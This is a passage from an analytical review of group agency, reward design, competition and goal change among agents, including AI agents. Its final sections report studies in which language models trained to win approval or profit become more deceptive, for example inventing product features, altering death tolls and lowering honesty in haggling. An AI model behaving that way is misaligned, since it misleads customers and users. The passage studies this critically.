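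Suppose three workers who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electric shocks. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise wins by two votes to one. If the workers decide by voting on the premises, the company will make a sacrifice that all three think is a mistake.

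Pettit, in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that groups with a purpose can't avoid choices like this one. A political party might decide by majority vote in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to increase other spending. Even if every member has been consistent, a majority may vote for the increase, which would contradict the party's earlier decisions. A party that often did this would be ridiculed and could not pursue its aims effectively. So it has to make its judgments consistent as a group, usually by letting past judgments constrain new ones. Pettit calls this "collectivizing reason".

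For Pettit, something counts as having beliefs and intentions if it forms and revises them rationally over time and acts on them. A casual collection of people that follows whatever the majority thinks each day doesn't qualify, but a group that collectivises reason does. Its judgments may also differ sharply from its members', as in the company example. In *Group agency*, List and Pettit therefore argue that companies, churches and states can be real agents, over and above the individuals in them. Their impossibility theorem is compatible with this view, because it implies that a group needs some organisation of its own to have a rational mind and can't get one just by polling its members on every question.

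This answers part of Rupert's objection to group minds, since the company's judgment doesn't just restate what its members believe. But the workers' votes on the premises and the rule for combining them still fully explain the decision, so Rupert could say that a group belief would add nothing to the explanation.

Members who foresee the outcome may also vote strategically. Suppose a worker who thinks the danger is serious, but opposes the sacrifice, votes that the danger is not serious. That premise now loses by two votes to one, and the company keeps the pay rise. To explain this result, we have to know what the worker wanted and what he expected the others to do. If we saw only the company's official judgments, we would think it had examined the evidence and found little danger.

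*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test of the dilemma and reaches a more sceptical conclusion. It found no discontinuity between the attitudes of groups and those of their members, only a gap between the rationality we expect of individuals and what we expect of majority voting. On this view, the theory of combining judgments helps us design institutions but does not show what kinds of minds exist. That seems right for the voting paradox alone, since three inconsistent majorities don't constitute a mind. It is less convincing for a party that keeps its commitments for decades as its members come and go.

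Even if Pettit is right, that does not make such a group *generally* intelligent. He describes its judgments as typically restricted to the narrow domain of its members' common purposes. The group also simply accepts or rejects propositions, without the degrees of belief that expected utility requires. And he assumes the common purpose from the start. A state or a trade union may have one, but a society whose members have separate objectives may not, and his argument does not supply one.

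### Rewarding members for the difference they make

The designer of an artificial society can choose the overall goal and then decide how to reward each member. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), the computer scientists David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer set out two requirements for these rewards. They should be *factored*, meaning that any action that increases a member's own reward also advances the overall goal. They should also be *learnable*, meaning that a member can tell how its own actions affect its reward, despite what everyone else is doing.

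A reward that does well on both counts is the *difference reward*:

Dᵢ = G(all) − G(all without i)

G is the value the whole group achieves, so member i receives the difference its presence makes to G. Wolpert and Tumer called their version the "wonderful life utility", after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

Suppose two agents each choose between a task worth 10 and a task worth 6, and a task counts only once even if both do it.

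| Choices | Value to the group | Rewards by task value | Difference rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose the first task | 10 | 10 and 10 | 0 and 0 |
| One chooses each task | 16 | 10 and 6 | 10 and 6 |
| Both choose the second task | 6 | 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 |

If the designer rewards each agent with the value of its task, both choose the first task, because it gives them 10 rather than 6 whatever the other agent does. The group's total is then only 10. With difference rewards, an agent that duplicates the other's work gets nothing, because the group would have done just as well without it. It would get 6 by moving to the second task, since that would raise the total from 10 to 16. Once the agents are on different tasks, neither can increase its reward by switching, so the total stays at 16.

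This works because G(all without i) doesn't depend on what agent i does, so any change in i's action changes Dᵢ and G by exactly the same amount. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* gives the general form, in which G minus any quantity that doesn't depend on the agent's own move is factored. The designer can choose that quantity to make learning easier.

A simpler factored reward gives every agent the whole of G. Our two agents would then split up as well, since each would receive 16 instead of 10. But as *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* explains, agents in a large system may struggle to detect their own effect on G. Suppose there are 100 other agents, and each one's contribution varies randomly and independently by about 5. The total then varies by about 50, and an agent would have to try each alternative more than 500 times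 to tell with reasonable reliability whether a move is worth 6. If the other agents' contributions don't interact with its own, the difference reward subtracts all of this noise, so one trial of each alternative is enough.

Another choice is to subtract the group's average value over all the actions the agent could have taken. Wolpert and Tumer call the resulting reward the "aristocrat utility". If one of our agents is already doing the first task, the other's two options give totals of 10 and 16, an average of 13. It would earn 10 − 13 = −3 for duplicating the first task and 16 − 13 = 3 for doing the second. The gap between the options is still 6. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, the wonderful life utility is usually slightly less learnable than the aristocrat utility but easier to calculate. In general, no factored reward can be perfectly learnable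 for every agent at once.

Factored rewards also don't guarantee the best result for the group. Suppose two agents use an old method worth 5 and could achieve 10 with a new one, but get nothing if they use different methods. If either agent switches alone, the total falls from 5 to 0, and its own reward falls too. Both may therefore keep the old method forever, although each would gain if they switched together.

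Difference rewards also don't have to add up to what the group produces. If it takes two agents to move a crate and moving it is worth 10, removing either agent leaves the crate where it is, so each gets 10 and the rewards total 20. This doesn't matter for AI agents in training, whose rewards are only numbers, but a firm that paid wages this way would lose 10 on every crate. The firm would also have to know what would have happened without each employee, which is easy to work out in a simulation but very hard in a real workplace such as a hospital.

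The main limitation is that somebody has to supply the objective G. Difference rewards can make many agents serve an existing objective, much as auctions can make the parts of a single agent serve one task. No member can raise its own reward at the expense of the whole, so the result is a team in Lee and colleagues' sense, however many agents it has.

### Agents composed of agents

In 2025, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that we should think of an agent as a coalition of cooperating subagents rather than, as is usual, a single entity with one set of beliefs and one goal. He thinks agents need this structure to be robust in difficult domains, especially those that require them to invent new concepts. On this view, a person and a society could be the same kind of thing at different scales, and it would be a mistake to expect either to have a single objective function.

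This makes some sense for the invention of concepts. A goal stated in terms of an old theory may no longer mean much when a new theory replaces it, and a coalition that describes the world in several ways is less likely to depend entirely on one of them. But this is an argument for variety within an agent, and a single agent can also consider several theories at once. To show that the variety requires subagents, Ngo needs to explain why each theory should come with its own interests.

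*Hierarchical Agency* calls for a mathematical theory of such systems that can describe real situations. The paper also requires the objects at every level to be of the same type, so that agents combine into something that is itself an agent. A theory in which agents vote and the outcome is a contract would not meet this requirement, because a contract is not an agent.

Harsanyi's theorem satisfies the first requirement, since members who maximise expected utility combine into a society that does the same. But it assumes that members share the same beliefs, so it describes most real groups poorly. Critch and Russell drop that assumption and still get something that behaves like a single agent with very odd beliefs. Simple majority voting can fail the first requirement, because it can produce cyclic preferences or contradictory judgments, which no rational agent would have.

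A theory of coalitions would also have to explain why members tell the truth about what they want. In the council example, the playground beats the car park by 0.6 × 10 = 6 to 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the driver claims that the car park is worth 20 to him, it wins by 8 to 6. Harsanyi's formula takes the members' utilities as given, so it can't correct for this exaggeration. A coalition could use rules that reward honesty, as the auctions inside a single agent do, or its members could bargain, with the option to leave if dissatisfied. Either way, the coalition might not maximise any fixed weighted sum of utilities, and competition might still give members reasons to change what they want.

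## How does competition change what an agent pursues?

Competition can change an agent's behaviour without changing its goals. A driver who exaggerates to the council how much he wants a car park still wants the same thing. A market with two firms helps to separate three effects. Suppose the firms sell the same product, the price is 20 minus the total number of units they sell, and each unit costs 5 to make.

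- *The objective stays the same, but its value depends on what others do.* A firm with the market to itself would do best to sell 7.5 units at a price of 12.5, for a profit of 56.25. If a rival sells 5 units, selling 7.5 brings in only 18.75, while selling 5 brings in 25. The firm sells less, but it wanted profit all along.
- *The final objective stays the same, but the steps towards it change.* A firm might build a very large factory mainly so that its rival cancels plans for one. It would have no such reason to build it without a rival.
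- *The objective changes.* Someone may deliberately give the agent a new goal, or agents with one goal may outcompete agents with another until few of the others remain.

Only a change of objective alters what the agent ultimately wants.

### Telling a manager not to maximise profit

Economists found in the 1980s that when there are few competitors, an owner who wants profit can often earn more by giving the manager a goal other than maximising profit. John Vickers analysed this idea, now called *strategic delegation*, in 1985. Fershtman and Judd worked out which goals competing owners would choose in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987). In their model, each owner cares only about profit but can pay a manager to maximise a mix of profit and revenue. The managers know each other's incentives when they decide how much to sell.

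Suppose first that both managers maximise profit. If the firms sell q₁ and q₂ units, the first firm's profit is

(20 − q₁ − q₂ − 5)q₁ = (15 − q₁ − q₂)q₁

For any given q₂, this is highest when q₁ = (15 − q₂)/2. The second firm's best output is likewise (15 − q₁)/2. Both conditions hold only when each firm sells 5. The price is then 10, and each firm earns 5 × 5 = 25.

Now suppose that the first owner puts a weight of w on profit and 1 − w on revenue. The manager maximises

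w(15 − q₁ − q₂)q₁ + (1 − w)(20 − q₁ − q₂)q₁ = (20 − 5w − q₁ − q₂)q₁

She therefore acts as if each unit cost 5w instead of 5. If w is 0.25, that is 1.25, and her best output is (18.75 − q₂)/2. The rival still sells (15 − q₁)/2. Both conditions now hold when she sells 7.5 units and the rival sells 3.75, at a price of 8.75. Each unit actually costs 5, so both firms make 3.75 per unit. Her firm earns about 28.1 in total and the rival about 14.1.

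The owner gains because the rival expects the manager to sell a lot and cuts back. A profit-maximising manager could not get the same result by announcing that she would sell 7.5. If the rival believed her and sold only 3.75, she could earn 31.6 by selling about 5.6 instead. The rival can work this out, so it wouldn't believe her. The new goal makes the plan credible because a manager who has it wants to sell 7.5.

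But the rival's owner can do the same. In this market, each owner's best weight on profit is 0.5 minus a quarter of the other owner's weight. If the other owner's weight is 1, for example, the best weight is 0.25. Both owners are choosing their best weight only when each chooses 0.4. Each manager then acts as if a unit cost 2, and sells 6 units. The price falls to 8, and each firm earns 3 × 6 = 18.

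| One firm's profit | Rival's manager maximises profit | Rival's manager maximises the 0.4 mix |
|---|---|---|
| Own manager maximises profit | 25 | 16 |
| Own manager maximises the 0.4 mix | 28 | 18 |

An owner earns more with the mix than with profit alone, whatever the rival does. But both owners would earn more if neither used the mix than if both did, so they face a *prisoner's dilemma*. Wolpert and Tumer designed their difference rewards so that members' goals would serve the group, but here each owner designs a goal solely for their own benefit.

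The two owners lose 14 between them, but their customers gain 22. The customers save 2 on each of the 10 units they already bought, and they get 2 more units for an average of 1 less than they would have been willing to pay. Competition over goals can therefore hurt the competitors and still benefit society as a whole.

Whether the *firm* now has a new objective depends on where we draw its boundary. The owner wanted profit throughout and hired a manager with another goal as a means to it. But the manager's goal is different, and it would still affect her choices if the rival closed down. A profit-maximising manager would then sell 7.5 and earn 56.25, while a manager with the 0.4 mix would sell 9 and earn 54 until the owner changed her contract.

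### When does the wrong goal pay?

The effect depends on having few competitors. Fershtman and Judd proved that owners move back toward rewarding profit alone as the number of firms grows, because no single firm can make the others cut output much. In the example, the weight on profit would rise from 0.4 with two firms to about 0.73 with ten and 0.97 with a hundred.

The effect also depends on what the firms choose, and it reverses if they make somewhat different products and set prices. Suppose each firm sells 20 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price, and a unit still costs 5. Managers who maximise profit will charge 10, and each firm will earn 50. The owners do better by penalising revenue, with a weight of about 1.14 on profit and −0.14 on revenue. Both managers then charge about 10.45, and each firm earns about 52. A manager who is reluctant to cut prices encourages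 the rival to charge more, so the distorted goals that owners give their managers help both firms at their customers' expense.

*Strategic commitment to pursue a goal other than profit* (Rtischev, 2012) shows that even when firms choose quantities, a firm with much lower costs can come out ahead. If one firm's unit cost is 3 and the other's is 7, the efficient firm's profit rises from 49 to 50 when both owners choose their best mix, while the other's falls from 9 to 2.

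Owners could also avoid the dilemma by signing contracts that require their managers to sell exactly 5 units, since a manager with no choice can't react to the rival's incentives. Fershtman and Judd accept that this would make the ordinary outcome stable if demand were certain. But owners who are unsure about demand want managers to be free to adjust sales to it, and that freedom also lets managers react to a rival.

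Real companies sometimes pursue revenue or market share at the cost of profit. Rtischev thinks strategic delegation is a possible explanation, but it is incomplete unless we know how a company makes its commitment public and believable. For instance, the company might hire a manager known for wanting to beat competitors. A simpler possibility is that some managers just like running large companies.

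An agent's goal is also hard to infer from its behaviour. Rtischev shows that several goals, and even some mistakes, lead to exactly the same behaviour. In the original example, each manager would also sell 6 units if she valued every sale at 3 more than its profit, if she wrongly believed that a unit cost 2, or if she overestimated the price by 3. We could not tell from the sales figures alone whether competition had given her a new goal or a false belief.

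### When goals evolve

A new goal can also spread without anybody choosing it. In the *indirect evolutionary approach*, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992, agents' preferences determine how they behave, their behaviour determines their material payoff, which might be money or offspring, and preferences that lead to higher payoffs become more common. Agents need not care about the payoff directly.

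For example, suppose that many firms meet in random pairs and can see each other's goals. Most want only profit, but a few want the 0.4 mix. According to the table above, a firm that meets a profit-maximiser earns 28 if it has the mix and 25 if it wants only profit. If it meets a firm with the mix, it earns 18 with the mix and 16 without. Selection favours the firms that earn more profit, so the mix spreads until nearly all firms have it and average profit has fallen from 25 to 18.

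Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2004) proved in *What to Maximize if You Must* that this effect extends beyond such markets. In almost every game, and for almost every family of distortions that make a player's goal differ from its actual payoff, some degree of distortion raises that payoff because of how opponents respond. So if agents with higher actual payoffs multiply, the population won't settle on maximising those payoffs.

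A small distortion usually helps an agent because it does little direct harm and can improve how others respond. If two firms each sell 5 and one increases its sales to 5.1, its profit falls by only 0.01, since 5 was already its best output. But if the rival sees the change coming, it cuts its own sales to 4.95, which raises the price and earns the first firm about 0.26. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) gives this as a general reason why preferences other than selfish ones can evolve. The distortion could also be towards generosity, in games where others respond well to it.

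This reasoning requires that others see the distortion. If the rival can't tell that a firm's manager puts a weight of only 0.25 on profit, it will go on selling 5. The manager will sell about 6.9, and her firm will earn 21.5 instead of 25. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, attribute the general finding to Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) among others. When agents meet at random and can't observe each other's preferences, selection weakly favours those who maximise the material payoff. Hidden preferences can't influence the opponent, so a distorted goal only lowers the agent's own payoff. However, Heifetz and colleagues showed that maximising the payoff need not win when agents observe preferences imperfectly, so a distorted goal doesn't have to be perfectly visible.

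Agents can also gain by faking a visible goal. In the example, a profit-maximising rival that thinks it faces a manager with the 0.4 mix sells only 4 units. If the manager secretly maximises profit, she can sell 5.5 units and earn about 30.3, compared with 28 if she really had the mix. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) raises this as a problem for the whole approach, since agents may evolve to signal that they like to cooperate and then betray anyone who believes them. If there are many cheats, others will stop trusting the signal, and the real preference will lose its advantage.

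Winning can also mean something different from earning a lot. Amir, Evstigneev and Zhitlukhin (2025), in *Contest vs. Competition in Cournot Duopoly*, compare ordinary competition with a contest in which the firms try to win a fixed prize. Suppose the prize goes to whichever of our two firms earns more. If one firm sells 7.5 and its rival sells 5, it wins by earning 18.75 to the rival's 12.5, although it would have earned 25 by selling 5. Selling 7.5 gives a firm the greatest lead over its rival, whatever the rival sells. But if both firms sell 7.5, the price falls to 5 and neither makes a profit. So if only the more profitable of two firms survives, selection can favour firms that aim to beat their rival over firms that aim to make money.

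### A commitment that others can exploit

AI agents might find it easier than people to show others what they will do. Ao and Wu mention the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard under which an AI agent publishes a card listing its provider, version and capabilities. The card doesn't yet certify how the agent will behave. They also model what happens when people can delegate to a visibly constrained AI.

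In the model, random pairs of people play a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while someone who defects against a cooperator earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. A quarter of the population are *conditional cooperators*, who get personal satisfaction worth an extra 4 from mutual cooperation. The others care only about what they earn. Players can't tell which type their partner is. Conditional cooperators would have to make up at least a third of the population for cooperating to be worthwhile for them, so everyone defects and earns 1.

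Suppose everyone can now choose between an ordinary AI agent, which can cooperate or defect, and a "moral AI", which can only cooperate. Players see each other's choice of agent before they act. In one equilibrium, half of the conditional cooperators choose the moral AI, and the other half cooperate when they meet it and otherwise defect. This brings some cooperation to a population that had none, but it also lets selfish people exploit users of the moral AI. Selfish people earn 1.5 on average, while conditional cooperators earn 1. If higher earners become more common, the share of conditional cooperators will shrink. When it falls to one seventh, they no longer want the moral AI, and everyone goes back to defecting.

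Here no individual's preferences change, but selection makes the population more selfish. Ao and Wu also found a possible remedy, which is to let people refuse to deal with anyone who uses an unconstrained AI. In one resulting equilibrium, everybody uses the moral AI and earns the same, so selection against cooperators stops. But in other equilibria selfish people still do better, so a right to refuse is not enough by itself.

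When agents can choose their partners, no particular kind of goal is guaranteed to win. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds that selfish agents can lose because they get stuck in arrangements that waste some of the available gains. Agents who care only about the total gains avoid this, but can lose by accepting too small a share.

### Do all free agents end up wanting resources?

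Marcus Hutter, who proposed AIXI, expects competition to have a much more uniform effect. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a society of AI systems or uploaded human minds that can build further agents. His argument has four steps:

1. Computing resources are limited, so the agents compete for them.
2. Agents whose goal is to acquire resources get more of them than agents with other goals.
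3. The successful agents spread and the others perish.
4. Therefore, whatever goals the agents had at first, the society soon consists mainly of agents whose goal is to compete for resources.

Hutter expects these agents to limit their hostility only when it is in their own interest. He compares this to how economic competition has mostly replaced war because modern weapons make most wars a loss for both sides.

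Step 2 blurs the difference between a new objective and a new means to an old one. An agent that wants to prove theorems has a reason to acquire computers, because it can prove more theorems with them. Hutter similarly thinks AIXI would probably copy itself if it believed copies would serve its goals. While the theorem-prover is gathering computers, it does as well as an agent that wants computers for their own sake, so selection can't favour either.

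The difference appears when the theorem-prover starts using its computers to prove theorems. Suppose this reduces its growth from 10 to 9 per cent a year, while a rival of the same size reinvests everything. The rival will be about 2.5 times as large after 100 years and 96 times as large after 500. Hutter is right about the direction, but selection works slowly if the agent spends little on theorems, and not at all while a patient agent puts them off. It is safer to conclude that competition favours agents that *act* to gain resources, which leaves open what they want the resources for.

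Strategic delegation raises another doubt about step 2, because wanting something is not always the best way to get it. In the two-firm market, a firm that wants only profit earns less than a firm with a different goal. If AI agents could inspect one another's goals, a sincere desire to keep promises might attract more trade than a desire for resources. Transparency also matters in a 2024 model by Ely and Szentes, described by Ao and Wu, in which machines containing AI copy themselves. AI that promotes its own copying can spread at the expense of efficient production, especially when others can't see clearly what it is doing. This supports Hutter's worry, but mainly for agents whose goals are hard to inspect.

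Human history suggests that goals can also lag behind what selection favors. Natural selection favors people who have more surviving children, yet Hutter cites research that links intelligence to economic success and to having fewer children. People still pursue the desires that evolution gave them, but their surroundings have changed faster than their genes. Software might adapt much faster, since copying a successful program takes little time. However, selection could shape a program's goals only if its copies inherited them, and a developer who modifies each new version could interrupt the process.

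The word "soon" in step 4 is also questionable. *Hutter on Singularity*, a response on the economics and future blog Overcoming Bias, notes that farmers quickly displaced foragers from land they could farm, but that farming has continued alongside industry for many of industry's doubling times. A faster-growing way of life displaces an older one quickly only if it needs the same resources. AI agents in data centres might coexist for a long time with other agents if they had little use for farmland, but agents competing for the same computers could not count on such coexistence.

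Hutter allows one exception. Constructive collaboration could replace competition if society could quickly and effectively remove those who broke its rules. He thinks this might require a single powerful world government, the loss of privacy and severe limits on individual freedom. Requiring everyone to conform might also make them less creative. In his view, such a society might be better described as a single organism or collective mind. Protecting members' goals from competition in this way would also make the society more like a team by Lee and colleagues' criterion, because its members could no longer pursue objectives that conflict with everyone else's.

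That probably wouldn't be justified if milder rules worked. Ao and Wu's right of refusal is much less drastic, since people can decline to trade with an unconstrained AI without a world government. But it depends on people being able to recognise such an AI, and on everyone settling into the better equilibrium.

Hutter also expects competition to make the surviving agents more intelligent, until they resemble AIXI as closely as their computing power allows. But selection alone doesn't guarantee this, since bacteria, as he points out, survive and replicate very successfully without being intelligent. Competition favors whatever works in a given environment, and general intelligence helps only if that environment is varied enough.

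### Can reward buy intelligence?

Competition could widen differences in intelligence between agents even if their goals stayed the same. In 2011, Hibbard's *Societies of Intelligent Agents* suggested that a free market would be unstable if agents could exchange reward for more capacity to process information. An agent with more capacity would earn more reward, which would buy still more capacity, so small initial differences would grow. People can already buy computers and books, but Hibbard considers the brain their most valuable means of processing information, and all human brains have roughly the same capacity. He expected technology to remove this limit during the twenty-first century.

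In this hypothesis, the agents still want reward and seek more capacity only as a means to it. Whether their capacities diverge depends on how much reward each added unit of capacity brings. Suppose one agent starts with 100 units of capacity and another with 400, and both spend all their reward on capacity.

| Reward from capacity | Smaller agent gains | Larger agent gains | New ratio between them |
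|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | 10 | 20 | 3.8 |
| Constant returns | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| Increasing returns | 10 | 80 | 4.4 |

With diminishing returns (in the table, reward grows with the square root of capacity), the smaller agent catches up in relative terms, although the absolute gap keeps widening. Every row includes the feedback Hibbard describes, so feedback alone doesn't ensure that the ratio grows. If Naam is right that harder problems bring sharply diminishing returns, agents that work on problems separately might become more equal.

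Direct competition makes divergence more likely. If only the best bidder wins a contract, a slightly better agent can take the whole reward, even if its last unit of capacity added little. Hutter similarly suggests that among agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage in universal intelligence might decide which survives. Hibbard cites his earlier work on adversarial prediction, in which agents gained or lost capacity as a reward, but describes it only as "some evidence". Because that work concerns direct competition, we can infer little from it about markets where both sides gain from a trade.

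Greater capacity also doesn't always mean greater intelligence. If the only task were noughts and crosses, an agent that already played perfectly could not improve with a faster computer. Hutter notes that universal intelligence has an upper limit too, since no agent can score higher than AIXI. So an agent with a million times another's capacity might score only slightly higher. But nobody knows how far below the limit humans are, and Hutter doubts that we are close to it.

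Agents in Hibbard's model can also sell each other information, which could reduce inequality. He calls an agent an effective language teacher if its messages sufficiently increase a pupil's reward. For instance, a short warning not to poke a wasps' nest saves the listener from learning by experience. A less capable agent could buy the results of a better agent's research without being able to do that research itself, much as a patient benefits from a drug she could never have discovered.

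This works only while the agents can understand each other. Hibbard feared that the most intelligent might eventually speak languages that the others could never learn. He proposed requiring a licence for any human or machine with greater than natural human intelligence, granted only if its values met certain standards of altruism. The licence might restrain what such agents did to everyone else, but it would not make their knowledge easier to learn.

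## What happens to the behaviour of AI systems trained in competition?

Researchers can observe some effects of competition directly by training AI systems against one another. A common method is *self-play*, in which an agent practises against copies of itself, as AlphaGo Zero did to learn Go. The rewards stay the same, for example 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but the task gets harder because the opponent improves along with the agent.

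Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, use the Elo ratings of chess to explain why self-play helps. In suitable units, a player whose rating is d higher than the opponent's wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). If one of two equal players improves by 0.1, that player's chance of winning rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent. For a player who is already 5 ahead, the same improvement raises the chance only from 99.3 to 99.4 per cent. Results against a much weaker opponent therefore give an agent little information about whether a change improved its play. Self-play avoids this problem by keeping the opponent close in strength.

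Self-play changes what the agent does but not what it is rewarded for. The agent is like the firm that sold less once it had a rival but pursued profit throughout.

### When beating the latest opponent isn't progress

Self-play assumes that an agent that beats its latest opponent would also beat the earlier ones. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, where a single learner can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back, just as an evolving population can.

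Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of this kind is the sum of a *transitive* part, in which a single rating determines who beats whom, and a *cyclic* part, in which each agent's wins against some opponents balance its losses to others. Most games have both parts.

Their answer is to score a population of agents instead of the latest one. When two populations meet, each uses the mix of its members that does best against the other's best mix, and the score is the average result. For example, these are the scores against a population that contains all three strategies:

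| Population | Score |
|---|---|
| Rock | −1 |
| Rock and paper | −1/3 |
| Rock, paper and scissors | 0 |

The second population does best by playing rock a third of the time and paper the rest, while its opponent plays paper two thirds of the time and scissors the rest. Adding an agent to a population never lowers its score, so the population can't cycle through the same strategies as a single agent can.

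But this score doesn't measure how well a population exploits weak opponents. If one agent could always force a draw, it would guarantee a score of 0 by itself, even if it never won. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore also measure the variety of effective strategies in a population. To increase it, they train each effective agent against those it already beats or draws with. Training rock to stop losing to paper would make it more like scissors, so the population would lose variety.

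The researchers tested this method on two games about dividing limited resources. In one, Colonel Blotto, each player divides ten coins among three areas and wins an area by placing more coins there. The new method did better than self-play and two other methods in both games. Self-play came last, partly because the comparison used only its final agent. When they kept every agent that self-play had produced, self-play slightly outperformed the two other methods in Blotto.

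Balduzzi and colleagues consider the performance of an individual agent meaningless in a purely cyclic game, such as rock-paper-scissors. This alone doesn't show that ability belongs to populations, because one player who chooses rock, paper or scissors at random has the same guarantee of breaking even on average as a population of three players who each always make a different choice. The population has an advantage only if no single agent can learn all the strategies and mix them.

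### A curriculum that nobody designs

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) proposes that competition and cooperation can generate their own series of lessons, called an *autocurriculum*. It gives the example of someone playing alone on a 19 × 19 board, trying to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. Once the player finds the best solution, which is to line the edge of the board, there is nothing left to learn. Go uses the same board but has an opponent, so each good strategy gives the other player a new problem to solve.

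Leibo and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and say only that the challenges may become more complex "under certain conditions". They need this qualification because the challenges in some games, like rock-paper-scissors, never get harder.

The best-known demonstration came later that year from OpenAI. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable objects. The agents went through six phases:

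1. The seekers chased the hiders, who ran away.
2. The hiders built shelters out of boxes.
3. The seekers used ramps to get over the walls.
4. The hiders put the ramps out of reach before the seekers could move.
5. The seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them to the shelters.
6. The hiders locked the boxes in place as well.

The teams were rewarded for hiding and seeking, not for using tools, and that reward stayed the same in all six phases while the learned behaviour changed. Baker and colleagues also report that competition led to skills more relevant to humans than those learned through *intrinsic motivation*, in which an agent earns rewards for things like exploring what is new to it. They suggest that competition may also scale better as environments become more complex. But the experiment doesn't show that competition would keep producing new strategies indefinitely, and a world with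 only a few kinds of object probably allows only a few rounds of invention.

Competition came closer to changing the objectives of DeepMind's capture-the-flag agents. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes a population of agents trained to play a team version of the video game Quake III Arena. A win comes too late to show which actions led to it, so each agent also had an internal reward, which determined how much it valued events such as picking up a flag. Agents that won less were replaced by agents that inherited, with small changes, the internal rewards of those that won more. The trained agents won more often than strong human players, both as teammates and as opponents.

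Here competition did change the quantity that each agent learned to maximise. But selection favoured whatever internal reward led to more wins, so winning remained the objective of the training process as a whole. This is a little like an owner giving a manager a goal other than profit to earn more profit. If an agent went on valuing flags in a game where they no longer helped it win, that would be a reason to say that its own objective had changed.

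### Language models that compete for an audience

In board games and hide-and-seek, the rules determine who wins, but language models often have to win people's approval, and false claims may help them do so. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training models to win approval makes them less honest. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three kinds of task: selling a product, campaigning for a candidate, and attracting attention to a news story on social media.

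In the sales task, a model read a real product description and wrote two pitches. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second method, called *text feedback*, the model also learned to predict what the customers thought of each pitch. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the results for misrepresentation and other faults.

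The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
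| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. For example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the description didn't mention silicone. Another wrote a post about a bombing and changed the number of deaths from 78 to 80.

The best-known figures from the study make the effect look larger and neater than it was. The reported 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation is an increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of Qwen's social media posts. The paper's summary also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. When Llama made the larger sales gain, its misrepresentation rose by only 5.7 per cent. The test used 1,024 products, so Qwen's increase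 in the first row of the table amounts to about four more deceptive pitches.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers and voters described only by facts such as age, income and education. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language in elections rose again. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. So the shift towards deception depends on the audience as well as the task.

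When people compared product descriptions written by Llama before and after training, they chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 per cent, so the gain in sales was not just a quirk of the simulation.

In this study, the models' learned behaviour and the measured outcome both changed, but there is no evidence that the models' final objectives did. A model trained to imitate successful pitches may only have learned a style that includes exaggeration. To find out whether it had acquired the objective of selling, researchers would need to check whether it still misled people when it had nothing to sell them.

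It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from competition. During training, the rival pitch was just another draft by the same model. A company with no competitors could train its model the same way, by asking customers which of two drafts they preferred, and might get the same result. The study is therefore better evidence about the danger of training for approval than about that of having rivals.

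### Rivals that bargain, bid and trade

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) describes a recurring pattern in earlier research, in which AI agents in markets behave worse once honesty and profit diverge. Three other 2026 studies examine this with agents that face one another.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models haggle over goods such as rice and soap. The buyer had a maximum price and the seller a minimum, and they exchanged offers and messages for a few rounds. If the buyer would pay up to $2 for a bag of rice and the seller would accept as little as $1, any price in between leaves both better off, and $1.50 splits the gain equally.

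The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its own profit as either buyer or seller, while the other side stayed the same. Training the buyer lowered the price by about 45 per cent of the available gain, or 45 cents for the rice, and training the seller raised it by 35 to 47 per cent of that gain. A judge model rated honesty from 0 to 4, and training lowered the buyer's rating by 0.35 and the seller's by up to 0.72. One trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's maximum, so buyers lost money.

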